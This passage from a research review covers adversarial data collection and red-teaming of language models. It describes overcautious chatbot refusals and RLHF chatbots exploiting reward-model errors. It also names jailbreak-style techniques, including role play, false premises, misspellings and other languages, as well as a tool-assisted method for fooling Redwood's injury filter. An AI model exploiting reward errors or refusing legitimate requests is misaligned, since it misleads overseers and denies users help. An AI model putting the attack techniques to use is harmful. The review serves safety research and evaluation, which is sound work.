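Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, compared a wider range of models without training any of them on the attacks. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did clearly better. RoBERTa, the model the attacks were written to fool, scored lowest, well below guessing.

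Because few sets of human attacks were available, Phang and colleagues ran their main experiment without human writers. They used an algorithm to remove the examples in four existing datasets that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models. The remaining examples were harder for almost all models. But when the algorithm had used the same pretrained model that was being tested, that model nearly always dropped in the rankings, often by several places, and never rose. They advised against measuring a dataset's difficulty on the model that helped create it, and cautioned that two human-written datasets were too few for firm conclusions about attacks by people.

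This bias also affects replay tests. *Beat the AI* (2020) offers a way to estimate its size. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, then retrained the model on its original training data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original model had answered none of the questions exactly right, while the retrained copies got between 12% and 19% right, depending on the type of model.

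None of these copies had been trained on any attacks, but in a replay test they would have resisted up to a fifth of the old ones. A score above zero therefore does not by itself show that training on the attacks helped, so the useful baseline is a model retrained without the new data. Bartolo and colleagues suggested targeting several models, as Nie and colleagues had done, to make the data less dependent on one training run.

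### Weak and strong targets

The main experiment in *Beat the AI* tested whether attacks on a weak model remain useful for a stronger one. Writers composed questions against BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older and much weaker system. Each target stayed fixed and had been trained only on SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions, so these were parallel collections rather than successive rounds. Writers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%.

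The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the writer's.

| RoBERTa's training data | Questions that had beaten RoBERTa | Ordinary SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| Attacks on BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Attacks on BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 |

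Questions written to attack RoBERTa itself raised its score on the hard questions by 18.9 points, and questions written to attack BiDAF, a different and far weaker model, raised it by 17.8. If the data had mainly captured each target's quirks, the BiDAF questions should have helped much less.

BiDAF, however, could not learn from the questions written to fool it. It scored 15.7 on such questions after ordinary training and 11.6 after training on them. As the conversational filters of 2019 also showed, a model has to be capable enough to learn from the examples that expose its weaknesses.

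The scores on ordinary questions were closer to what Bowman and Dahl feared. They fell steadily as the target model became stronger, and by more than 10 points with attacks on RoBERTa. One reason is that the attack questions were unlike ordinary ones. In samples of 100, the passage contained the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the attacks removed the loss. RoBERTa then scored at least 86.5 on ordinary questions with each set of attacks, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone, and kept its gains on the hard questions.

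The attacks differed somewhat depending on the target model. Questions that required a comparison made up 11% of the attacks on BiDAF but only 1% of those on BERT and 3% of those on RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was worse at comparisons. Attacks that exploit one model's weakness can still be useful for training other models. On DROP, another dataset of hard questions in which comparisons are common, both BERT and RoBERTa did best after training on the attacks on BiDAF.

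Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people to answer. At least one of three other crowdworkers matched the writer's answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Some of the unmatched questions were valid but difficult, and others were unclear.

### A randomized study with one round

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) compared attacks with ordinary examples by similar writers working on the same passages for similar pay, which none of the experiments above did. They randomly assigned 741 writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model present. All the writers worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions on each passage they were given. Everyone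 earned $0.75 per passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. There was only one round, and the target models never changed.

The researchers used the results to build three matched training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first set contained questions that had fooled BERT. If three of the five questions about a passage had done so, the second set included three random questions by writers who had been trying to fool BERT, and the third included three ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

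| Test | Successful attacks only | Random sample of attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on RoBERTa, from *Beat the AI* | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Attacks on BiDAF, from *Beat the AI* | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Models trained on the adversarial sets did better on attacks, including attacks on other models, and usually did worse on other data. The last four rows come from a group of 12 outside datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary data, often by more than 10 points. The main exception was DROP, which was also collected using a model to reject easy questions.

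Training only on successful attacks generally did worse than training on a random sample of attempts. Kaushik and colleagues took this to mean that trying to fool a model shapes the data more than succeeding does. The successful questions also covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts against BERT and 50 of the successful ones. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked about them less, and the date questions they did ask rarely fooled it. Bowman and Dahl had described this loss of coverage.

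Labelling errors may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. When a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so such errors would be concentrated among the questions that seemed to fool the model, as they were in *Adversarial NLI* before checking.

Nie and colleagues had concluded instead that confirmed successes are much more valuable than other attempts. But they had checked each success, and they tested only on successful attacks from the same rounds. Whether a developer should keep failed attacks seems to depend on how carefully people check the labels and on whether the model will face anything besides attacks.

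Mixing in other data made a large difference here too. Kaushik and colleagues added each set to the 23,100 ordinary questions that the target models had originally been trained on. With successful attacks added, RoBERTa still scored about 10 points lower on NewsQA and 9 points lower on TriviaQA than with new ordinary questions added. It also scored lower on both than with the original data alone. With the random sample of attempts added instead, it came within 3 points of its score with new ordinary questions on nine of the 12 outside datasets, and scored 6 points higher on DROP. Much of the damage therefore came from including only the successful attacks.

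### Twenty rounds with a moving target

Kaushik and colleagues could not test what happens when the target model improves, which is the point of working in rounds. Wallace and colleagues designed their 20-round experiment to test this. Updating a general model that many times would have taken years, so they shrank the task. All the hypotheses were about the same ten passages, taken from old books on science, history and other subjects, and there were only two labels: the hypothesis followed from the passage or it didn't. At that scale, a few hundred examples can noticeably improve a model, and each round took about a day.

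Three groups of writers each produced 550 examples per round. One group saw no model, one attacked a static RoBERTa, and one attacked a dynamic RoBERTa trained on everything its group had written so far. Label checks reduced each group's 11,000 examples to between 6,900 and 7,700, with the fewest left in the dynamic group. The training data included attempts that had failed to fool the model, unlike the randomized study's sets, which contained only successful attacks.

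Eight researchers wrote 1,000 test examples about the ten passages without using a model. Of these, 21 were removed because crowdworkers' answers showed they were unclear. People got 93.2% of the labels right.

For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. Beyond that point, more ordinary examples helped little, while adversarial examples continued to improve accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on static data scored in between, and the differences among the three were statistically significant. The models ranked in the same order on a second test, which pooled examples held back from all three groups.

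Wallace and colleagues attribute the slow start to the difficulty of the examples. A small set of varied and difficult examples gives a model few patterns it can learn, but a large set can cover most of what the task requires. Their measurements of the data support this explanation.

| | No model | Static target | Dynamic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
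| Similarity to the nearest other example (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Examples written against the dynamic target were the most varied and complex. Their grammar became more complex from round to round, while that of the other two groups stayed about the same. Here drift widened the data instead of narrowing them. There is also some support for the opposite fear, that a static target narrows the data. Examples written against the static target used more distinct word pairs than ordinary ones but were slightly more similar to one another, as might happen if writers kept returning to the same unrepaired fault.

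The last row covers the shortcuts that originally motivated adversarial collection. Attacks contained fewer clues that gave away the label without the passage, but updating the target did not reduce these clues further. Removing this shortcut therefore does not explain any benefit of dynamic data over static data.

Examples written against the dynamic target cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because people took longer to write and check them, so ten rounds of attacks cost about as much as 20 rounds of ordinary collection. Wallace and colleagues still considered the attacks better value, since ordinary examples had largely stopped helping by then. A project that could afford only a few rounds would have done better with ordinary examples.

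### How much of the gain was specific to the target

RoBERTa was both the target of the attacks and the model trained on them, so some of its gains could have come from overfitting to the target. To check, Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three finished datasets. Its score on the researchers' test rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data.

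The order was the same, which counts against the claim that adversarial data merely reflect one model's oddities. But the advantage was smaller. Replacing ordinary data with dynamic data reduced errors by about 16% for ALBERT, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, so by this rough measure more than half of the benefit carried over. The rest may have been specific to RoBERTa, or ALBERT may have had less room to improve because it did better with ordinary data, and one additional model is not enough to tell which.

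Wallace and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on two sets of inference examples about other passages. One, HANS, is designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. The other contains ordinary examples from types of text missing from the model's earlier training data. On both sets, the models trained on the three datasets did about as well as the original RoBERTa, whether their data was collected adversarially or not. Thousands of examples about ten passages may be too narrow a basis for learning about inference in general.

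The charge of overfitting thus covers both overfitting to the target model and overfitting to the kind of examples people wrote. The data were useful to other models, in this experiment and even more clearly in *Beat the AI*, but they were much less reliable on material unlike those examples.

### Why both studies can be right

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarially collected data was usually worse for general-purpose training, while Wallace and colleagues found that it was eventually better. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things.

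The outside tests in the randomized study used other kinds of passages and questions, from biomedical text to trivia, while the main test in the 20-round study used the passages the writers had worked on. When Wallace and colleagues tested on other passages, the adversarial data lost their advantage too. A developer could expect both results from the same attacks, which would thoroughly cover the material the writers worked on but do little for anything else.

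The amount of data also differed. The matched sets in the randomized study had about three questions per passage, and the final sets in the 20-round study had about 700. Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data gave better results while their datasets were small, so a study that stopped after one round would have shown only that result.

After 20 rounds, with enough examples, the static data collected against a fixed target also beat ordinary data, so updating the target explains only part of the gain. On ALBERT, switching from ordinary to static data gained 1.5 points, and switching from static to dynamic data, collected against an updated target, gained another 1.2.

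Differences in checking may also have contributed. The relabelling in the 20-round study would have removed many false successes of the kind that could have entered the randomized study. No experiment varied the amount of data, the checking and the distance of the test separately, so nobody knows how much each explains. The 20-round study also covered only one task and ten passages.

### From language tasks to safety training

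These experiments are the best controlled evidence on whether repeated rounds produce general improvements, but several of their conditions do not hold when a developer trains a chatbot to resist harmful requests. Nie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their method would extend to other classification tasks, but that its use for text-generating models was "less clear".

The case for adversarial data is stronger in chatbot safety training than in question answering. Most people who use a question-answering system are not trying to fool it, so better results on attacks do little to make up for worse results on ordinary questions. A chatbot's safety training exists largely because some users will attack it, so gains on new attacks, which almost every study found, matter much more there. Losses on ordinary material still matter, because for a chatbot they could mean false refusals or less useful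 answers. The experiments suggest keeping plenty of ordinary data in the training mix, and perhaps the failed attacks as well.

Average accuracy is also a weaker guide in safety. A model that judges 84% of hypotheses correctly is more useful than one that judges 79% correctly. But an attacker who finds a method among the remaining 16% can reuse it and share it, so a 26% reduction in errors may bring a much smaller reduction in harm. None of these studies let writers attack the final models to measure how long they took to find a successful attack.

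The range of possible inputs also differs. Writers in the 20-round study had only ten passages and could cover most of what one could say about them. Harmful requests to a chatbot have no such limit, and they can be in any language and extend over many turns. Even after many rounds, safety training may therefore have too little data to cover this variety, and adversarial collection did worst under that condition.

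A passage, a hypothesis and the correct label mean the same thing whichever model a developer trains on them. The most basic difference with preference data is that they also contain responses, usually from an earlier checkpoint. Preference data can therefore depend on the target model in two ways, through the attacks that happened to work and through the responses that people compared. The ALBERT and RoBERTa results in *Beat the AI* bear only on the attacks. They don't show whether a comparison between two answers from an old checkpoint is still useful for training a new model whose own answers have changed.

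## 2022: Anthropic, Redwood Research and DeepMind

By 2022, the models under attack included chatbots with tens of billions of parameters, which developers were starting to train with RLHF. In the best-known published attempt to keep the preference data for this training up to date, the AI developer Anthropic retrained a chatbot about once a week on new human comparisons. These new comparisons were all about helpfulness, although later writers often cite the project as an example of repeated red-teaming. In two other projects, at the safety research organization Redwood Research and at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, people attacked a model again after it was retrained on earlier attacks.

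### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with 52-billion-parameter chatbots. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with them and saw two possible responses at every turn. Those asking for help chose the more helpful and honest response, while those red-teaming chose the more harmful one. The conversation then continued from the chosen response.

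The researchers found that a reward model trained on these choices became less reliable as training pushed the chatbot's scores up. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train a chatbot. The two models gave the chatbot's responses similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors that only the first model made.

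Bai and colleagues thought the reward model had seen too few high-scoring responses, so they used their best current chatbot to produce more. In this process, which they called iterated online RLHF, crowdworkers compared the chatbot's responses. The researchers added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those to train new chatbots. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks, training each new chatbot from the same early model instead of from the previous week's version.

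Anthropic often gave crowdworkers several snapshots at once, taken from different weeks and different points within a training run, to keep the pairs of responses varied. This also let the researchers compare versions directly and see whether the chatbot was improving.

The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 74% of test comparisons from the original chatbot, 70% of those from an intermediate system and 67% of those from the weekly chatbots. The figures compare three datasets and do not track change from week to week. Bai and colleagues took them as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. They noted that good responses are rarer in the training data and that two good responses tend to be close in quality, both of which would lower accuracy too. The labels were also noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about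 63% of the time in a sample of about 320 comparisons.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbots from the weekly cycle to those trained only on the earlier data. But the newer chatbots also had about 20% more training data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another on the same total, with about 15,000 each from the original model, the intermediate system and the weekly chatbots. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot trained on the mixed data.

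This is good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number between worse ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because only a third of the second chatbot's data came from the weekly cycle and another third came from the intermediate system. The experiment also covered only helpfulness.

The crowdworkers changed as well as the models. About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data in an early phase, and Anthropic kept working with those whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated. Bai and colleagues expected the quality of the work to have improved over the project, which would favour the later data even in the equal-size experiment. They also suspected that workers who had done the task many times turned to "more esoteric interactions" because Anthropic discouraged repetition. They did not measure this drift, which would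 come from the workers' experience and would happen even if the target model never changed.

### What the weekly data contained

Bai and colleagues group their comparisons by the system that wrote the responses. Anthropic had trained the original model to behave as though every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The intermediate system used rejection sampling, in which the original model wrote several responses, usually 16, and the system showed only those a reward model scored highest.

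| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly RLHF chatbots | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons thus came from a model that had no RLHF yet, and none came from the weekly chatbots. The final chatbots did have safety training, because their reward model was trained on all three sets. But each week's new data covered only the latest chatbot's responses to ordinary requests, so the reward model was never trained on that chatbot's responses to attacks.

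The weekly cycle is therefore evidence about refreshing preference data in general. It can't show whether repeated attacks make a chatbot safer, how attacks change from round to round, or whether the attack data overfit to the target model.

### Refusals, and choosing the more harmful response

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. When they scored one chatbot's responses to red-team prompts, the average was near the top of the range of the red-team data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were well within the range of the helpfulness data.

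The first of their two reasons is that declining is easy to learn. A chatbot that can recognize a harmful request can score well with a one-line refusal, but helping users takes many different skills.

The second is how they had collected the data. Red-teamers chose the more harmful of two responses and the conversation continued from there, so it had usually gone wrong by the second or third turn. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a chatbot dealing well with a persistent attacker. Bai and colleagues had wanted the chatbot to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they compared to the work of a hostage negotiator, but the data had almost no examples of this after the first turn.

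Anthropic chose this method because it let writers explore how badly the model could behave. In early trials, it had asked them to pick the less harmful response while still trying to provoke harm, which confused some of them and led to mistakes. However, the method Anthropic chose can be poor for correcting the faults it finds. The researchers partly solved this problem by using more helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and planned to have writers choose the best response in future.

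The missing red-team data from the weekly cycle probably did not cause the refusals, since they appeared in earlier models. The two problems more plausibly had a common source, though Bai and colleagues do not draw this inference. The reward model had learned about attacks almost entirely from the original model's responses, so it had little basis for judging the much more cautious responses that RLHF produced. New attacks on the weekly chatbots would have supplied examples of such responses, but probably not a full solution, because if writers had still picked the more harmful response, a curt refusal and a thoughtful one would have looked about equally good.

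The weekly data may even have reduced the refusals slightly, because they raised the share of helpfulness comparisons from 69% to 73%. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the less harmful response, and those trained only on red-team data did much worse than chance at predicting the more helpful one. But the largest models were the least sensitive to the exact mix, so a shift of four percentage points probably had little effect.

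### One step of the loop: 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's red-teaming in more detail. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Each attack was a whole conversation, so the number of attacks is not directly comparable with the counts of comparisons above.

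Red-teamers attacked four types of model without knowing which type they were facing. The plain model had a single example conversation to show it the format, and the prompted model had 14 examples of good behaviour. The other two used a reward model, one to select the best of 16 responses and the other to train the chatbot by RLHF.

The largest group, 17,739 attacks, was on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. Ganguli and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons from these attacks, along with helpfulness data, and used it to build the rejection-sampling and RLHF models. Writers then made 3,081 attacks on the largest RLHF model. This attack, retraining and second attack make up one step of the loop. Ganguli and colleagues do not report retraining another model on those 3,081 attacks. Anthropic released them with the others, which may have added to the impression that its weekly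 cycle included red-teaming.

They measured the writers' success by the writers' own ratings, from 0 to 4, and by the reward model's score for how harmful the chatbot's worst response was.

| | By the reward model's score | By the writers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF models | Harder to attack as they grow | No clear trend with size |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack, with RLHF equal at the largest size | Hardest to attack |
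| Prompted model compared with plain model | Little difference | No discernible difference |

The study's best-known result, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow, depends on the first measure. RLHF had trained these models to get high scores from the same kind of reward model, so their good scores partly reflect that training. Any reward model errors that the chatbot had learned to exploit would make it look safer than it was. The writers' ratings avoid this problem, and they showed no such trend.

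Those ratings are also noisy. Ganguli and colleagues asked three other people to judge 1,000 of the attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the original rating and the three new ones was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49. This much noise could easily hide real differences between models.

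Rejection sampling has the strongest support, because both measures favour it. It is also the method that leaves the underlying chatbot unchanged, like the filters that worked best for Xu and colleagues in 2020. However, the researchers had the impression that the rejection sampling systems tended to avoid harm by being evasive, and they did not measure how often these systems declined legitimate requests.

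The result for the prompted model shows why it matters to let people attack the improved system. Anthropic had previously found that the same kind of prompt made a model less toxic on a fixed set of test inputs, but the prompt made no noticeable difference against people who could adapt their attacks.

The 38,961 attacks still left large gaps. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce harmful output when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no attacks of this type. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful programs. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused one sentence as a template and filled in different words, as writers had in the hate-speech rounds. Anthropic paid most writers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed.

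### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, tested whether retraining on attacks could make failures extremely rare. In a deliberately simple task, a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a filter had to block any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The filter had 304 million parameters and was first trained on about 166,000 labelled examples, based mostly on fan fiction.

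The team then ran three rounds, each with a different method of attack.

1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got a low injury score from the filter.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful passages, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the filter.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

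After each round, people labelled the new passages and the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far. In both rounds with human writers, the team also replaced the target partway through with a version trained on the attacks collected up to then. In the first round, it did this to make the attacks more varied.

Because the attack method changed with every round, differences between rounds are weak evidence about the filter. A separate test at the end provides better evidence. Over two weeks, the same contractors used the same tool to attack all four filters, from the original to the last. Each contractor was randomly assigned a filter each day, without knowing which one it was. This design removes most of the problems with comparing rounds over time. The filters had also trained on equal numbers of examples, because the team removed an ordinary example for every attack it added.

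Contractors took longer to fool each successive filter. A smaller test without the tool showed a similar increase between the first and last filters. The table gives the average minutes contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

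In both cases the required effort roughly doubled. Expressed as successes per hour, the kind of measure Meta later reported for Llama 2, the rate with the tool fell from about 4.6 to 2.3. But contractors with the tool needed only 6 minutes more against the final filter than contractors without it had needed against the original, so the tool cancelled most of the gain from three rounds.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each filter on the attacks that had fooled the others. The last filter caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier versions, but attacks aimed at the last filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining faults were mostly old ones rather than side effects of retraining. This is stronger evidence than the similar finding by Dinan and colleagues, because Redwood's contractors had to fool only the current filter.

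The remaining failures also seemed milder, often implying injuries instead of describing them. A researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each filter without knowing which filter they had fooled. The ratings fell somewhat with each addition to the training data, though this was one person's judgement of a small sample. Attacks were also harder to label than ordinary passages. Two people disagreed on about 10% of attacks, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages.

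Performance on ordinary stories did not change. In a test of about 100,000 passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final filters each missed two. Both wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, because the team had set them to reject anything with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. This did almost no harm in story writing, since the language model could try another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same is unlikely to be true of chatbots, because one that refused a quarter of legitimate requests would be nearly useless.

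Redwood later revised its view of the project. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), lead researcher Daniel Ziegler, writing under the username dmz, said that the original announcement had been too positive and that the team had fallen well short of its goal. After publication, a colleague spent around 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage with an explicit and gruesome death that the final filter rated as almost certainly harmless.

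The team also found that the filter had barely learned from the attacks. At the usual cut-off of 50%, it classed over 99% of the tool-assisted attacks held back from training as harmless, although people had labelled most such attacks as injurious. Any protection it gained came from small differences between very low scores. As with BiDAF in the question-answering experiments, the model may have been too small for the data to help much.

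dmz suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognize telltale signs of the attacks, without becoming better at detecting injuries in general. This would be a form of overfitting to the writers' methods. The test on attacks aimed at other filters can't rule it out, because all those attacks came from the same contractors using the same tool.

He blamed this partly on having too few rounds. The team had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. He argued that if the team had collected attacks in many small batches and updated the filter after each, the familiar tactics would soon have stopped working. Eventually, only attacks that looked like ordinary stories would have succeeded, and the filter would have had to learn about injuries to stop them.

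He presented this as informed speculation. The 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives it some support, though on a much narrower task.

He also identified a problem that more rounds would not have fixed. Contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they naturally wrote borderline cases. The filter therefore saw few examples of the worst failures, which Redwood most wanted to prevent. dmz proposed rewarding contractors for severity instead. The most severe example came from a team member who had set out to find one, so the later failures may seem mild partly because contractors were not trying to write severe ones.

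### Sparrow: attacking one rule at a time

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow could support its answers with search results. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour. They wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, including rules against making threats, claiming to have feelings and giving financial advice.

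People did two tasks. In one, they chose the best of several responses. In the other, they tried to make the chatbot break a single assigned rule, then said whether they had succeeded. DeepMind used the choices to train a reward model for preferences, and the rule-breaking attempts to train another that estimated the probability that a conversation had broken a given rule. It used both models to train a better chatbot, and people then repeated the two tasks with that chatbot. DeepMind added each cycle's data to the data from earlier cycles.

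This arrangement avoided the problem Anthropic had with its red-team data. Red-teamers did not have to choose between responses, and the people who did choose always picked the best one. DeepMind also trained the chatbot directly on its own responses from attacks in which it broke no rule and behaved well overall. Failed attacks became examples of how to deal with an attacker, which Anthropic's data had lacked.

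In the final test, people trying to make Sparrow break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, a much lower rate than for the versions without RLHF. People also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the original model, so it had not become safer just by saying less. The 8% figure is for the complete system, which wrote eight candidate responses to each message and used the reward models to select one. Glaese and colleagues compare finished systems and do not give a violation rate for each cycle, so their results show that the whole process worked but not how much each new round of attacks contributed.

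Training for preferences alone made the chatbot more popular but also made it break more rules. Starting some of the training conversations from attacks reduced the violations, and so did adding the score for following the rules. Doing both reduced them most. People wrote some of these attacks, and a language model generated the others.

Unlike training on old comparisons, DeepMind's method gave the chatbot the beginning of a past attack and used reward models to score the new response it wrote. An attack on an early version could therefore still be useful for a later one, whose answers would be quite different. But the accuracy of the scores depended on the reward models.

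Sparrow was no better than the earlier versions at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against groups, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. Searches often turned up convincing material in support of a bad answer. Many of the people who compared responses had never done the red-teaming task, and may not have noticed when an answer they preferred broke a rule. DeepMind had also collected less data on these rules to protect its workers from distressing material.

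The researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the original model to test whether assigning rules helped. About half the writers were asked to make the model break one particular rule. The rest could try to elicit anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other people then checked the conversations against all the rules. Writers were more likely to get the model to break a rule when it was assigned to them than when they had a free choice. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people seldom thought to try.

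The specific rules also made labelling more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between labellers was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. A reward model that scored each rule separately was also better at spotting violations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it ranked the first as more likely to be a violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

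Assigning rules also gives a developer some control over drift, although Glaese and colleagues did not study this. If writers spread their attempts over the rules in the same proportions every round, a falling success rate can't result from a shift toward other kinds of harm, though writers might still change their approach within a rule. But nobody is assigned a harm that the developer has not thought of. In the free-choice conversations, writers found at least 19 cases of harm that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous or private information. A programme that used only assigned rules would probably have missed most of these.

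Neither method can find a fault that appears only across many conversations. A chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues tested for such patterns separately and found that RLHF had made some of them worse. Some of their test questions about people from different social groups were ambiguous, and the right answer was that there was not enough information. On these questions, the score for stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because the trained chatbot was less willing to say that it did not know.

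## 2023: Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

Meta released its Llama 2 language models in July 2023, with chat versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes two sources of attack data. Writers sent adversarial prompts to recent checkpoints every week while collecting preference data. Separately, more than 350 people took part in a series of red-team exercises, and Meta trained later models on what they found.

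The Llama 2 paper gives two measures of progress over the rounds but few of the details needed to interpret them. Later in 2023, researchers at Peking University ran a much smaller programme called Safe RLHF and released its data.

### Adversarial prompts in the weekly data

Meta's writers first wrote adversarial prompts, each paired with the safe answer they wanted from the chatbot. After a few thousand of these pairs, Meta switched to preference data because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the ones people wrote.

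For each safety comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt meant to elicit an unsafe response, read two responses and chose the safer one. The instructions grouped attacks by subject (crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice) and by technique, such as role play, false premises, misspelling or another language. Meta's batches included these attacks, unlike Anthropic's weekly online data from 2022. Having annotators choose the safer response also avoided the problem Anthropic had when its red-teamers chose the more harmful one.

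The writers' labels give a rough idea of how often the attacks worked. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. About 44% of all responses were unsafe (half of the 18%, plus the 35%). Meta left out any pair in which the writer had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. It also did not break the figures down by week, so they don't show whether attacks became less successful over time.

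Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. When one response was safe and the other was not, the safety model scored the safe one higher 94% of the time. When both were safe, its ranking matched the writer's choice only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned to recognize violations but not much about what makes one safe answer better than another, such as why a thoughtful explanation is better than a curt refusal.

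The programme collected 1.4 million comparisons, most of them about helpfulness, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356. The last three batches, which came from later and better models, made up 45% of the total. Meta collected comparisons on the latest versions to keep its reward models accurate as the chatbot's responses changed. It also took responses from both the new model and its predecessor, so the same comparisons showed whether the new one had got worse.

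As the chatbot improved, writers more often rated the two responses as nearly equal. This fits Anthropic's finding that better responses are harder to tell apart. But the weekly prompts are poor evidence of drift. Meta had asked writers to start with simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones, so the prompts would have become harder even if the model had never changed.

### What the third version forgot

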